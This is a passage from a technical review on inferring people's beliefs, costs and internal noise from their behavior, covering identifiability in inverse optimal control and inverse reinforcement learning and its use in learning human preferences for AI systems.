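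Beck and colleagues find it strange that neural circuits should be noisy up to the brain's visual motion area and quiet after it. They suggest that this area is adapted to natural motion and handles moving dots badly, whereas the eyeball is simple enough to control almost optimally. The 92% figure can't test this explanation, because it shows at which stage the errors arise but not what causes them. They therefore propose comparing two stimuli that carry equal information about direction, one of which suits the motion neurons better. If wrong inference is responsible, the sensory share of the variance should fall for the better-suited stimulus. They similarly predict that, in models with a slow-speed prior, the fitted noise should be much larger for moving dots than for equally informative moving stripes.

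Later work attributes somewhat more of the variability to the motor side. *Shared Mechanisms Drive Ocular Following and Motion Perception* (2024) found that reflexive eye movements and perceptual judgments varied together from trial to trial, but only later in the tracking response and with longer presentations. The eye movements were also more variable than the judgments. The paper proposes that the two systems share sensory noise and each adds its own noise, although some of the extra variability in the eye movements may be measurement error.

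Arm movements seem to vary partly because people plan them differently each time. In 2006, Mark Churchland, Afsheen Afshar and Krishna Shenoy linked monkeys' variable reaches to activity in motor areas before the arm moved. According to *Fluctuations in Human Corticospinal Activity Prior to Grasp* (2019), such activity explains about 50% of the trial-to-trial variation in reach speed. *High-fidelity musculoskeletal modeling* (2020) also supports a role for planning. Its simulated arm, whose only noise grew with the motor command, was slower for smaller targets, as people are, but did not match the durations of real movements.

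Beck and colleagues cite the reaching result as support, because planning a reach requires a model of the limb and limbs are too complex to model perfectly. But someone with a fixed, wrong model of their arm would make the same wrong plan every time for the same reach. The model could add variability only by amplifying something that varies from reach to reach, such as their sense of where the arm is.

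Some of the variation may come from learning. According to *The 9th annual computational and systems neuroscience (cosyne) meeting*, a 2012 conference report, Kris Chaisanguanthum and colleagues found that reaches drift over several minutes and that this drift makes up 20 to 40% of the variance in reaching. Activity in the motor areas predicted the drift well. The researchers suggest that the brain keeps adjusting to its latest errors, which are partly random. If so, the drift comes from a belief that keeps changing rather than from a fixed false belief or noise in the hand's movements.

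### Showing the identical stimulus again

An experimenter can separate fixed errors from fresh noise by presenting exactly the same stimulus twice. A person with a wrong rule will make the same mistake both times, while fresh noise will differ. Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the two responses and $r^*$ the best possible response to that stimulus. Averaged over many stimuli,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r_1-r^*)(r_2-r^*)\big] = \text{mean squared fixed error}, \qquad \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(r_1-r_2)^2\big] = \text{variance of the fresh noise}.$$

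This works when the experimenter controls everything that varies. Suppose the two cues are marks on a screen that scatter around a hidden target with variances of 1 and 4. A person who averages them will miss the best response by 0.3 times the distance between the marks, and will miss by the same amount when the experimenter replays them. Averaging gives an error variance of 1.25 rather than the optimal 0.8, and the whole excess of 0.45 comes from these repeatable misses.

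If the scatter arises in the person's own eyes and ears, the experimenter can present the same object again but cannot reproduce the same sensory errors. The same wrong weights then magnify new errors on each trial.

| Where the cues' errors arise | Excess variance that repeats | Excess variance that looks like fresh noise | Fresh noise left with the best weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on the screen | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
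| Half on the screen, half in the nervous system | 0.225 | 0.225 | 0.4 |
| All in the nervous system | 0 | 0.45 | 0.8 |

In the last case the test would attribute all of the variability to noise, although better weights would remove 36% of it.

In an extreme example, Beck and colleagues simulated two units that judged the tilt of a striped pattern, with a little noise in each pixel to represent noise in the eye. One unit used the best filter for the pattern, and the other used a filter meant for stripes half as wide. The wrong filter hardly responds to the real stripes, so scaling its output up to the normal size also amplifies the noise. The standard deviation of its responses was 54 times that of the best filter's. Both units were right on average, so repeating the pattern would have revealed no fixed error.

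The test also requires fixed errors to stay constant between presentations. If a person's errors drift over a few minutes, as they do in reaching, the drift will look like fresh noise when two presentations are half an hour apart. Experimenters can check for drift by comparing repetitions that are close together in time with ones that are far apart.

### Noise in the reasoning itself

Drugowitsch, Wyart and colleagues (2016), in *Computational Precision of Mental Inference as Critical Source of Human Choice Suboptimality*, used such a test in a task where visual noise hardly matters. On each trial, participants saw between 2 and 16 striped patterns, called cards, at about three per second, and had to say which of two decks they all came from. The two decks' cards mostly tilted in opposite directions, but the tilts overlapped heavily. A card tilted by exactly 45° multiplies the odds in favor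 of one deck by 2.7, and a vertical card provides no information. The best strategy is to add up the evidence from all the cards.

People chose worse than this strategy allows. Drugowitsch and colleagues considered three possible reasons: noisy vision, noisy reasoning (in interpreting each card or adding up the evidence) and noise in the final choice. Noise in the final choice should not depend on the number of cards, but in 22 participants the excess variability grew almost in proportion to that number. Noisy vision could produce this growth only if people could not reliably distinguish tilts less than 19° apart. In a version with three decks, this threshold had to be 23°, even though the patterns were of the same kind.

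A second experiment with 17 people measured vision directly. On half the trials, a tone signaled that they should classify only the last card, and they could distinguish tilts that differed by about 2.4°. When Drugowitsch and colleagues fitted all three kinds of noise together, noise in reasoning accounted for 89% of the excess variability in the first experiment and 96% in the second.

In the third experiment, 18 people saw each sequence of cards twice without being told. Fixed errors accounted for 33% of the excess variability with two decks and 37% with three. Much of this came from giving too much weight to the latest cards and to cards close to vertical or horizontal. Most of the rest was random noise in the reasoning, which alone removed about 29% of the information in each card when there were two decks. The split between fixed errors and noise was about the same whether the repetitions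 were close together or far apart, so slow drift is unlikely to explain the noise.

These results support Beck and colleagues' view that variability arises mainly in inference, but not their view that it comes mainly from wrong inference, because most of the error did not repeat. Wrong weights may still have magnified some of the noise, since a person who gives the last few cards too much weight also gives too much weight to the noise in interpreting them. But vision was too precise for magnified sensory noise to explain much of the error. The task was fairly simple, whereas Beck and colleagues expect wrong inference to dominate in complex tasks.

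*Noise in Cognition*, a 2025 review, calls this kind of variability computational noise, to distinguish it from sensory and response noise. Drugowitsch and colleagues suggest that the brain may approximate a belief by drawing a few random samples from it, which would make its estimates vary slightly.

Poor memory for a prior could produce similar errors. Acerbi, Vijayakumar and Wolpert (2014), in *On the Origins of Suboptimality in Human Probabilistic Inference*, ruled this out by keeping the prior on the screen. They showed 24 people a row of a hundred dots representing children in a courtyard. One child, chosen at random, had thrown a ball. Participants saw where it landed and had to pick out the thrower. The thrower was more likely to be where the dots were dense, and longer throws were less accurate. People still fell short of the best strategy, but they did about as well when the dots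 formed two clusters as when they formed a bell curve. In earlier experiments, where people had to learn the prior, they had much more difficulty with two-peaked priors.

Acerbi and colleagues compared 24 models of the participants. The best one combined noisy estimates of the prior, occasional lapses of attention and a noisy decision rule under which the probability of choosing a position is proportional to

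$$p(\text{position}\mid \text{cue})^{\kappa}.$$

If two positions have probabilities of 70% and 30%, a person with $\kappa = 1$ will choose the better one 70% of the time, and a person with $\kappa = 3$ will choose it 93% of the time. This rule is much like the softmax rule for the forager. The model also had to allow for mistaken beliefs about how accurate the throws were. Models with false beliefs but no decision noise fitted much worse, and so did the best model when Acerbi and colleagues gave it the correct accuracies. So people seem to have had both mistaken beliefs and noisy decisions. The power rule cannot show whether the noise arose in their reasoning or when they chose a response, and Acerbi and colleagues leave this open.

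### How a fit misplaces the error

An analyst whose model lacks one of these causes will attribute its effects to another. For example, if the analyst assumes that the woman who averages sight and sound weights them correctly, her variance of 1.25 implies standard deviations of 1.25 and 2.5 for the two senses instead of 1 and 2. Each estimate of $\sigma$ is 25% too high because it includes the effect of her false belief.

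An analyst can just as easily mistake internal noise for wrong inference. A second woman weights the cues correctly but adds fresh noise with a variance of 0.45 while combining them, which brings the total variance to 1.25. If the analyst has measured each sense separately and uses a model with no noise in the reasoning, the only weight between 0 and 1 that gives this total is 0.5. The analyst would therefore conclude that she wrongly trusts her ears as much as her eyes.

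The experimenter can tell the two women apart by moving the sound a known distance while the object stays in view. The first woman's answer will shift by half that distance and the second's by a fifth. In a tracking recording, the target's movements serve a similar purpose, because the cursor's response to them gives information about the tracker's gains. But the four tracking models of Straub and colleagues contain no noise in the reasoning, so any such noise ends up in the estimates of $\sigma$, $\sigma_m$ or another parameter.

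People may also be wrong about how noisy their reasoning is. In six experiments, Herce Castañón, Moran and colleagues (2019), in *Human noise blindness drives suboptimal cognitive inference*, asked people to judge the average tilt of an array of striped patches. They conclude that people allow for noise in early vision but are unaware of noise that arises later, when they combine items that disagree. Kwon and colleagues' agents cannot make this mistake, because they always know how noisy their observations are.

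A model with that restriction would mistake some internal noise for an unsteady hand. Suppose a person has a perfectly steady hand, and her prior and her visual noise each have a variance of 1. She unknowingly adds more noise, also with a variance of 1, before weighing the observation against the prior. She gives the observation a weight of 1/2, though 1/3 would be best, and her responses have a variance of 0.5. An analyst who knows her prior will infer from the weight that $\sigma$ is 1. That explains a variance of only 0.25, so the analyst will wrongly attribute the other 0.25 to her hand.

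*Imperfect Bayesian inference in visual perception* (2019) recommends fitting models of both Bayesian and simpler strategies, each with precise and with imprecise calculation. Evidence that people use a Bayesian strategy would then no longer count as evidence that they are optimal.

### When inference has a cost

All of these accounts treat imperfect inference as a failure. But thinking takes time and energy, so it may be sensible to leave some uncertainty unresolved. Olivos-Castillo, Schrater and Pitkow (2025), in *Frugal inference for control*, add this cost to the control problem. Their agent minimizes the expected total of

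$$s_t^\top C_s s_t + a_t^\top C_a a_t + C_n\, I(s_t;b_t),$$

where the first two terms are the usual costs of missing the goal and of moving. The third charges a price $C_n$ for every bit of information that the agent's belief $b_t$ contains about the state $s_t$.

Suppose, in an example not taken from the paper, that a person is unsure of a target's position, with a variance of 1, and that looking carefully would reduce the variance to 0.5. Reducing the variance to $D$ requires her to hold $\tfrac12\log_2(1/D)$ bits of information. If each unit of squared error has a cost of 1, she should use everything she sees as long as the cost per bit is below 0.69. At a cost of 1 per bit, she should stop at a variance of 0.72, and above 1.39 per bit, she should not look at all.

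Olivos-Castillo and colleagues found the same kind of threshold in LQG problems. When the penalty for using information is low or the penalty for errors is high, the agent uses all the available information. Past the threshold, it switches to inference that uses less information, and several strategies become equally good. A "skeptical" agent largely disregards new observations and corrects its errors gradually, while a "credulous" agent trusts new observations too much and keeps reversing direction. In a simulation of a cart balancing a pole, both kept the pole up at the same total cost.

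The simulated agents know exactly how the world works, but each frugal strategy looks like optimal inference by an agent with a false model of the world. The skeptical agent, for example, behaves as if random disturbances were smaller than they are, much like the tracker who thinks the dot is sluggish. An analyst using inverse rational control could therefore attribute different false beliefs to two agents that have identical costs and no false beliefs. The analyst might also underestimate how much the agents dislike moving, because frugal agents make stronger movements to compensate for their poorer estimates. These results come from simulations, so they do not show that people use these strategies.

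A cost of inference can also explain forgetting. *Resource-rational account of sequential effects in human prediction* (2024) considers people who predict the next item in a sequence and pay more for more precise beliefs. Their best belief is

$$p(\text{belief}) \propto \big(\text{prior}\times\text{likelihood}\big)^{1/(\lambda+1)},$$

where $\lambda$ is the price of precision. If $\lambda$ is 0.25, the exponent is 0.8, and each observation loses a fifth of its remaining influence every time another arrives. This is leaky integration, which the navigation studies treated as a fault in reasoning. Someone who wrongly believed that the statistics of the sequence kept changing would discount old observations in nearly the same way. The overweighting of recent cards in the experiment by Drugowitsch and colleagues could have either origin.

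Different costs lead to different errors, so researchers can test for a cost by looking at the errors people make. In *Biases and Variability from Costly Bayesian Inference* (2021), a cost on precision makes people's estimates of probabilities less extreme than the true values, while a cost on unpredictability makes people underestimate the chance of rare events. The paper notes that most existing experiments used events with a probability of one half and calls for ones that cover a range of probabilities.

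An experimenter could distinguish a cost of inference from a false belief by raising the reward for accuracy. If inference is costly, the tracker should then process more of what she sees, and her Kalman gain should move toward the best value. If she instead has a false belief about the dot, she has no reason to change her Kalman gain, though she may put more effort into moving. Costly inference could therefore explain why larger rewards lowered the fitted perceptual noise in an LQG model, but better attention could also explain it.

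## Which parameters behavior can and cannot determine

An analyst who cannot separate two parameters may only need more trials. But sometimes different parameter values predict exactly the same behavior. The parameters are then unidentifiable, and the analyst needs a different experiment or an extra assumption, because more trials of the same experiment won't help. This can happen even when the agent knows exactly how the world works.

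### Costs that leave no mark

If we multiply all of an LQG agent's costs by ten, its gains stay the same. The analyst therefore has to fix one cost by convention, and the tracking models set the weight on squared distance to 1. If one tracker then has a fitted effort cost of 6 and another has 3, the first may dislike moving more than the second does, or she may care less about staying on the target. Similarly, doubling all of a softmax agent's rewards and its temperature $\tau$ leaves its choice probabilities unchanged.

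Costs can also differ in more than scale and still produce the same movements. Suppose someone steers a heavy cursor by pushing it. Let $x$ be its distance from the target, $v$ its velocity and $u$ the push, which sets its acceleration. Here are two possible running costs:

$$x^2 + 2v^2 + u^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad (x+v)^2 + v^2 + u^2.$$

A person with the first cost cares only about distance and speed, while a person with the second also minds moving away from the target more than moving toward it. The best policy for both is $u = -x - 2v$. The costs differ by $2xv$, the rate at which $x^2$ changes. Over a whole movement, this difference adds up to the final $x^2$ minus the initial $x^2$, whatever path the cursor takes, so neither person has a reason to push differently.

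In 1964, Kalman asked which costs make a given control rule optimal. *Inverse optimal control problem in the non autonomous linear-quadratic case* (2024) notes that the answer is not unique in general, even if we count proportional costs as the same. *Characterizing Identifiability and Generalization for Inverse Receding-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Regulator Problems* (2026) studies controllers that make a new short-range plan at every step. In some cases, only finitely many costs fit the behavior, and an analyst can list them and check whether there is just one. In other cases, a continuum of costs fits the behavior.

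The same thing happens with rewards in general decision problems, where it is called potential-based shaping. Take any function $h$ of the state and change the reward to

$$r_h(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[h(s')\mid s,a] - h(s).$$

The best policy does not change. Suppose the forager can walk between its boxes in one step and $\gamma$ is 0.9. Let $h$ be 1 at box 2 and 0 elsewhere. The forager gets a bonus of 0.9 for setting off to box 2, loses 0.1 for each step it stays there and loses 1 when it leaves. After discounting, the bonus and losses always cancel, so the forager has no extra reason to visit box 2.

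The added and subtracted rewards stop cancelling if the world changes. Suppose the path becomes slippery and half of the attempts to reach box 2 fail. The altered reward would still add 0.9 for every attempt, but would subtract reward for staying and leaving only when the forager got there. Each attempt would seem to be worth 0.45 more than it is, so an analyst who had inferred the altered reward would predict too many attempts, even though it fits the original behavior perfectly.

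*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, with fixed and known dynamics, behavior determines the rewards of a softmax-like agent only up to shaping and changes to rewards in situations the agent never reaches. Economists often remove the ambiguity by assuming they know the reward of one "anchor action" in every state, such as zero for doing nothing. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, credits this solution to work published in 2002. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, watching the agent in two environments instead determines the rewards up to a constant if the environments' transition rules differ enough. But the agent has to know both sets of rules, which inverse rational control does not assume.

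### Weak controls or a dislike of effort

To see what happens when the agent's beliefs are also unknown, take the one-dimensional agent that closes a third of the gap it perceives. Its actions have a true strength of 1, meaning that a movement of one unit changes the gap by one unit. Suppose the agent believes the strength is $b$. Its Riccati equation and control gain are then

$$S = 1 + S\,(1-bL), \qquad L = \frac{bS}{r + b^2S}.$$

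The first equation gives $S = 1/(bL)$. If $L$ is $1/3$, then $S = 3/b$, and the second equation becomes

$$r = 9 - 3b.$$

An agent that correctly judges the strength of its actions ($b = 1$) and has an effort cost of 6 therefore behaves like one that thinks its actions are half as strong as they really are ($b = 1/2$) and has an effort cost of 7.5. An agent at one extreme has no effort cost but thinks its actions are three times as strong as they really are. It makes a movement a third as large as the gap because it expects that to close the gap completely.

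If these agents see the gap perfectly, nobody can tell them apart by watching them do this task. A real person who thought her controls were weak would probably notice the gap shrinking faster than she expected, but these agents, like the forager, never revise their parameters.

When the agent's view is noisy, the false belief leaves a trace. The agent uses $b$ to predict where its last movement has left it, and it relies on this prediction because it can't fully trust its eyes. In the likelihood calculation, the next estimate is half the true gap plus some fraction of the old estimate. That fraction, the last entry of the joint matrix $F$, is

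$$(1-K)(1-bL) - KL.$$

With $K = 1/2$ and $L = 1/3$, it is 1/6 for the agent with correct beliefs and 1/4 for the agent that thinks its actions are half as strong as they are. The second agent keeps its old estimate longer because it doesn't expect its movements to have changed much.

This trace is faint. If the accurate agent is the real one and the analyst knows everything else, a 1,200-step trial typically favors it by only about three to one, and reaching a thousand to one takes about six trials. If the analyst also has to infer how large the agent thinks the target's random steps are, the trace may be unusable, as the last column of this table shows.

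| | Accurate | Thinks its actions are weak | Thinks its actions are weak and the steps are large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believed strength $b$ | 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Believed variance of the steps (truly 1) | 1 | 1 | 1.8 |
| Effort cost $r$ | 6 | 7.5 | 10.8 |
| Kalman gain $K$ | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/5 |
| Control gain $L$ | 1/3 | 1/3 | 5/18 |
| Recordings with a noisy view | – | Slightly different | Identical to the accurate agent's |
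| Share of the gap closed per step with a clear view | 33% | 33% | 28% |
| Total movement in the dark after a clear look at a gap of 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.67 |

The third agent has two false beliefs that offset each other. Thinking its actions are weak makes it hold on to old estimates, but thinking the steps are large makes it trust new observations more. It also acts less strongly on its estimate. Its movements therefore have exactly the same statistics as the accurate agent's, and an analyst could not tell the two apart even with a record of every command. As with the trackers with swapped gains, different parameters produce the same behavior, but here an analyst who mistook one agent for the other would be wrong about three parameters.

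The last two rows suggest better experiments. With a clear view, the third agent closes less of the gap than the others. Hiding the target and the cursor works even better. An agent that can't see has to rely on its own predictions, so it moves until it thinks it has closed the gap, covering a total distance equal to the gap divided by $b$. Effort cost affects how quickly it moves but not how far, so this experiment measures the belief separately from the cost.

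### Any behavior is optimal for someone

Analysts have a lot of freedom to explain behavior by false beliefs and unusual costs, because a model can have far more unknowns than behavior can determine. In a task with ten states and three actions, the agent's choice probabilities provide only 20 independent numbers. The model has 301 unknowns: 30 for the agent's rewards, 270 for its beliefs about where each action leads and one for its discount factor.

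Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, extend this argument by splitting a person into a reward function and a "planner", which turns the reward function into behavior and includes any biases and false beliefs. They assume the observer knows the person's entire policy, so the observer isn't limited by missing data. For any reward function, there is still a planner that produces that policy.

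A preference for simpler pairs of reward and planner does not rule out all the absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and find that some absurd pairs are about as simple as a pair can be. In one, the person wants nothing and acts as they do anyway. In another, the person wants only to do exactly what they do, and in a third, they want the opposite and always pick the worst option. More generally, reversing both the reward and the planner in a sensible account of someone adds very little to the program. The reversed account fits the behavior just as well, but implies that the person hates everything they seem to like.

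These results are partly informal because the length of a program depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that one could design a language in which the sensible account is the shortest. The reversal still seems hard to escape, since any ordinary language can express a minus sign briefly. They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they reason, which no observation can supply, even if the observer watches the person in more environments.

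Inverse rational control makes such an assumption by requiring the planner to be optimal for some internal model. This restricts the possible explanations, because a belief that explains one action also affects what the planner should do next. Suppose a guest flips a switch and a lamp comes on. She may have wanted light, or she may have wanted darkness and been wrong about the switch. If she wanted darkness, she should flip the switch back when she sees the lamp. If she leaves it on, the analyst can still claim she wanted darkness, but only by adding that she also misreads what she sees. An analyst who allows any internal model can keep adding false beliefs like this, so the restriction helps only if the family of models is small.

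### What economists assume about beliefs

Economists face the same problem when they infer preferences from decisions about work, schooling or saving. They usually assume rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the real probabilities. *Dynamic decisions under subjective expectations* (An, Hu and Xiao, 2018) cites Charles Manski's 1993 point that observed choices can fit many combinations of beliefs and preferences. It then shows that, under certain conditions, an analyst can infer both without assuming rational expectations.

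An and colleagues analyze decisions with a final period, when choices depend only on preferences because there is no future to have beliefs about. One period earlier, choices also depend on what people expect to happen next. If preferences and beliefs stay the same over time, the change in behavior between the two periods provides information about the beliefs. An and colleagues show that this can work even if the analyst never observes the final period.

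The two agents with different values of $b$ and $r$ show how much a deadline can help. Suppose both see the gap perfectly and know when the trial ends.

| Movements left | $b = 1$, $r = 6$ | $b = 1/2$, $r = 7.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Many | 33% of the gap | 33% of the gap |
| 3 | 29% | 17% |
| 2 | 24% | 12% |
| 1 | 14% | 6% |

Both agents make less effort near the end of the trial because there is less time left to benefit from a smaller gap. The one that thinks its actions are weak slows down sooner because it expects the benefit of each movement to take longer to outweigh the effort. The tracking fits use the settled gains for the whole trial, so they leave out the information in this timing difference.

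When there is no final period, the method of An and colleagues needs an additional state variable that affects people's utility linearly and changes in a way the analyst knows. The survey *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) describes this as assuming that people have rational expectations about that one variable. With or without a final period, the analyst must also know the discount factor and the distribution of the random influences on choice, and people must not be learning. So the method replaces the assumption of rational expectations with several weaker ones.

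An and colleagues applied their method to American survey data on whether women worked. They found that people with low household incomes overestimated the chance that their income would rise, while people with high incomes overestimated the chance that it would fall. With accurate beliefs, women with low and medium incomes would have been more likely to work, and women with high incomes less likely. An economist who assumed rational expectations would have had to attribute these choices to preferences rather than to mistaken beliefs.

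Beliefs are easier to infer when the analyst already knows the reward. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of professional tennis players, who presumably want to win. Economists could use players' choices of serve direction to infer how they think each direction affects their chances of winning. Neuroscientists can similarly reward monkeys with juice, but this does not tell them the monkey's effort cost.

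Some randomness in people's choices also helps identify their beliefs. If someone always bets on the likelier of two outcomes, an analyst can't tell whether they think its probability is 60% or 90%. *Who is More Bayesian* (2025) shows that random choices make beliefs identifiable in theory, because people waver more when they are less sure, but warns that identifying them can be hard in practice. Suppose a correct bet pays 1 and the person follows a softmax rule. Someone who puts the probability at 90% and has a temperature of 0.4 will choose the likelier outcome 88% of the time. So will someone who puts it at 70% and has a temperature of 0.2. To separate them, the analyst must compare their choices across bets with different odds.

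### What a small family buys

The usual reply to the objection that any behavior is optimal for some agent is that researchers fit only a restricted family of agents. Wu and colleagues let their forager be wrong about the numbers in its task but not about the task's structure. With so few parameters, most conceivable behavior would not fit. For example, every agent with a fixed $b$ and $r$ closes the same fraction of a large gap as of a small one. If a person with a clear view closes 20% of small gaps and 50% of large ones, no values of $b$ and $r$ can explain this, so the analyst learns that the family is wrong.

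This reply is good but limited. It makes the method open to refutation, but passing the test shows only that a family contains an agent that behaves like the person. A family with $b$ fixed at 1 and a family with $r$ fixed at 7.5 could both pass the same test and give different accounts of the same person, so the choice between those accounts depends on the analyst's assumption.

This may not matter for some purposes. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines what an agent might do in a new situation, given every internal model that fits its past behavior. All the agents on the line $r = 9 - 3b$ will respond the same way if the target starts taking larger steps in plain view, so an analyst can predict that response without knowing which agent is the right one. Their responses differ in the dark, so the analyst can only give a range there.

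### What the consistency theorems assume

An estimator is consistent if it approaches the true answer as the data accumulate. Two recent theorems establish this for nonlinear control problems.

*Consistent inverse optimal control for discrete-time nonlinear stochastic systems* (Wang, Zhang and Ringh, 2025) models the cost as a weighted sum of known terms, such as squared distance and squared effort. It estimates the weights by convex optimization, so every local optimum is global. With enough recordings and a precise enough approximation, the observed behavior is arbitrarily close to optimal under the estimated cost. The estimated weights approach the true ones only if just one set of weights fits the behavior.

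Wang and colleagues leave open when that is so, but give an example where it fails. If the best action is always to do nothing, costs of $a^2$ and $a^4$ on the action $a$ explain the behavior equally well. Their follow-up, *Consistent inverse optimal control for infinite time-horizon discounted nonlinear systems*, allows for noise in the recordings. But the analyst has to know the distribution of that noise, for example from calibrating the sensors, and the recordings have to cover every situation that matters.

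Both theorems also assume that the analyst and the agent know the dynamics and that the agent sees the true state, so they don't apply to an agent with false beliefs. If an analyst assumed that the agent with $b = 1/2$ and $r = 7.5$ knew its own strength, the estimated effort cost would converge to 6 with more data.

*Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) handles shaping differently. It uses a least-squares criterion to select one of the many rewards that fit the behavior, and bounds the error in estimating that reward. This gives the analyst a well-defined target, but there is no reason to think the agent actually has that reward.

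### Checking a fit

Recovery tests on simulated agents can expose many of these problems before researchers collect any data. If $b$ and $r$ were both free and the view were clear, the estimates would scatter along the line $r = 9 - 3b$, and each would depend on where the search began. The simulation should have as many trials as the real experiment. It should also cover the range of parameters real subjects might have, because two parameters may be easy to separate in one part of that range and hard in another.

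A joint posterior shows the same problem in the fit itself, and Straub and colleagues suggest using Bayesian methods this way to study identifiability in their nonlinear models. The parameters should be examined together, not only through their averages. Suppose an analyst gives $b$ and $r$ flat priors over all positive values and has unlimited data from the accurate agent, for which $b$ is 1 and $r$ is 6. The posterior averages will be 1.33 and 5, both partly determined by the priors, and the standard deviation of $b$ will stay at 0.85 however much data the analyst adds. An interval that stops shrinking as data are added is a sign that the experiment cannot determine the parameter. Trying a different prior is another simple test, since an estimate that changes with the prior does not depend on the data alone.

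Predicting new data is a stronger check, but only if the rival explanations predict different results. If an analyst holds back a fifth of the trials from the same experiment, every agent on the line will predict them equally well. Changing the size of the target's steps doesn't help either when the view is clear, because the control gain doesn't depend on step size. The analyst should first find a condition in which the remaining candidates predict different behavior and then test them there, as in the experiment that hides the target and cursor. This works only if the subject's costs and beliefs stay the same in the new condition, which is also required when separating priors from costs in perceptual judgments.

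None of this will reveal an assumption that the simulated agents and the fitted model share. To check for that, researchers can fit the model to simulated agents from outside its family, such as agents that learn during the session, get tired or have noise that lasts for several frames, and see which parameters change to compensate. Suppose the model family assumes that every agent knows how strong its actions are, and the simulated agent is the one that doesn't mind effort but thinks its actions are three times as strong as they are. If the agent has a clear view, the model will fit perfectly but estimate an effort cost of 6 when the true one is zero.

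## Use in learning human preferences for AI systems

Engineers often find it hard to write down a reward for tasks such as driving or tidying a room, so they use inverse reinforcement learning to infer one from human demonstrations and then train a system to pursue it. Errors in the inferred reward matter more when a system acts on it. If the inference method assumes that the demonstrator understood her situation, it will treat her mistakes as evidence of what she wants. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) gives the example of people who move a robot arm badly because the controls are unfamiliar, which leads the robot to infer the wrong goal.

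Most of these methods allow for random mistakes by assuming that people, like the simulated forager, choose by a softmax rule. But a false belief leads to the same mistake repeatedly, which looks just like a preference, and more demonstrations only strengthen the system's wrong inference.

According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the largest published application is in Google Maps. Engineers fitted a reward with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. Fitting a reward to behavior can therefore be useful without a model of drivers' beliefs. But in such data, a driver who avoids a fast road because she wrongly expects traffic looks the same as one who dislikes the road. Only the first driver would change her route if the app told them both that the road was clear.

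### Fitting rewards and dynamics together

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (Herman, Gindele and colleagues, 2016) allows for false beliefs by treating the agent's rewards, the real dynamics and the agent's belief about the dynamics as separate unknowns.

In the test, a simulated agent crossed a satellite photograph divided into squares. It earned more reward on light squares, such as roads, and the most at its goal. Its moves went in the intended direction 80% of the time in the open but only 30% of the time in forest, where it otherwise stayed put or slid to one of the other neighboring squares. Each time it tried to move forward, it therefore advanced an average of 0.8 squares in the open and about 0.13 in forest, so a shortcut through the trees saved time only if it was less than about one-sixth as long as the open route.

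An agent moving across a photograph divided into squares may go around the forest because it dislikes dark squares or because it knows that forest is hard to cross. If the agent rarely enters the forest, its recorded moves there provide little evidence of how hard crossing is, but Herman and colleagues' method also uses the detour as evidence. The method needed far fewer demonstrations than two existing methods and predicted behavior better on a second photograph.

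However, the method assumed that the simulated agent's beliefs were correct, as they were. This assumption lets the method treat the agent's choices as evidence about the real world. If the agent had been wrong about the forest, the method would have learned the same error. Herman and colleagues left cases where beliefs differ from reality for later work.

### Helping players who misjudge a game

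Reddy and colleagues took up false beliefs two years later and split the problem in two. They first watch a person do tasks whose rewards they know, and infer how she thinks her actions work. They then use this internal model to interpret her actions when they don't know her goal. (Wu and colleagues cited both this paper and Herman and colleagues' in 2018, so inverse rational control developed with some knowledge of the AI work.)

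In the first stage, the analyst assumes that the person follows a softmax rule and plans with her own transition rule $T_\theta$, which may be wrong. The analyst then looks for the $T_\theta$ that makes the person's recorded actions most probable, given the known rewards.

One task isn't enough to infer what a person believes each button does. If the person always heads for the same target, the analyst can explain any behavior by supposing that the person thinks every button leads straight there. Reddy and colleagues therefore use several tasks with different targets. In some tests, they also assume that the person expects only outcomes that some action could really produce.

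The first tests used simulated users. One believed that a sliding object had no inertia, and so kept overshooting when steering it. The method correctly recovered this belief from 1,000 demonstrations for each of 49 targets.

Then 12 people played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Each player made five attempts at each of nine landing sites. Of the seven settings in the game's physics, game speed mattered most to the fit. People played as if the game ran more slowly than it did.

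To help a player, the computer takes her button press $a_{\text{player}}$, uses $T_\theta$ to work out where she expects to go, and chooses the action that comes closest to taking her there under the real rule $T_\phi$:

$$a = \arg\min_{a'} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(T_\theta(s'\mid s,a_{\text{player}})\,\big\|\,T_\phi(s'\mid s,a')\big).$$

The computer doesn't need information about where the player wants to land. With the computer's help, players landed successfully more often and crashed less. Their agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale, and they made 84 actions per minute instead of 18.

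This is good evidence that the help worked, but weaker evidence that the method correctly inferred what players believed. Reddy and colleagues compared the help only with no help. The spacecraft moved 30% more slowly with help, and other ways of slowing it down might have worked too. A player who understands the physics but reacts slowly would also play as if the game were slower. Reddy and colleagues note that people may know the real rules but plan with simpler ones to save effort.

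The study also provides no evidence that the method can detect differences between people. The computer helped each player using a model fitted to earlier players, and a later fit to that player's unassisted attempts gave the same model.

Reddy and colleagues tested the inference of unknown rewards only in simulation. They scrambled a simulated user's direction buttons on a grid of 49 squares. A standard method learned the wrong rewards when it assumed the user knew what the buttons did, but learned accurate rewards when given the user's inferred beliefs. A variant of Herman and colleagues' joint fit did better than chance but much worse than this two-stage approach. Reddy and colleagues say that fitting beliefs without known rewards is usually too difficult in practice, as Armstrong and Mindermann's argument would suggest.

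### How wrong the model of a person can be

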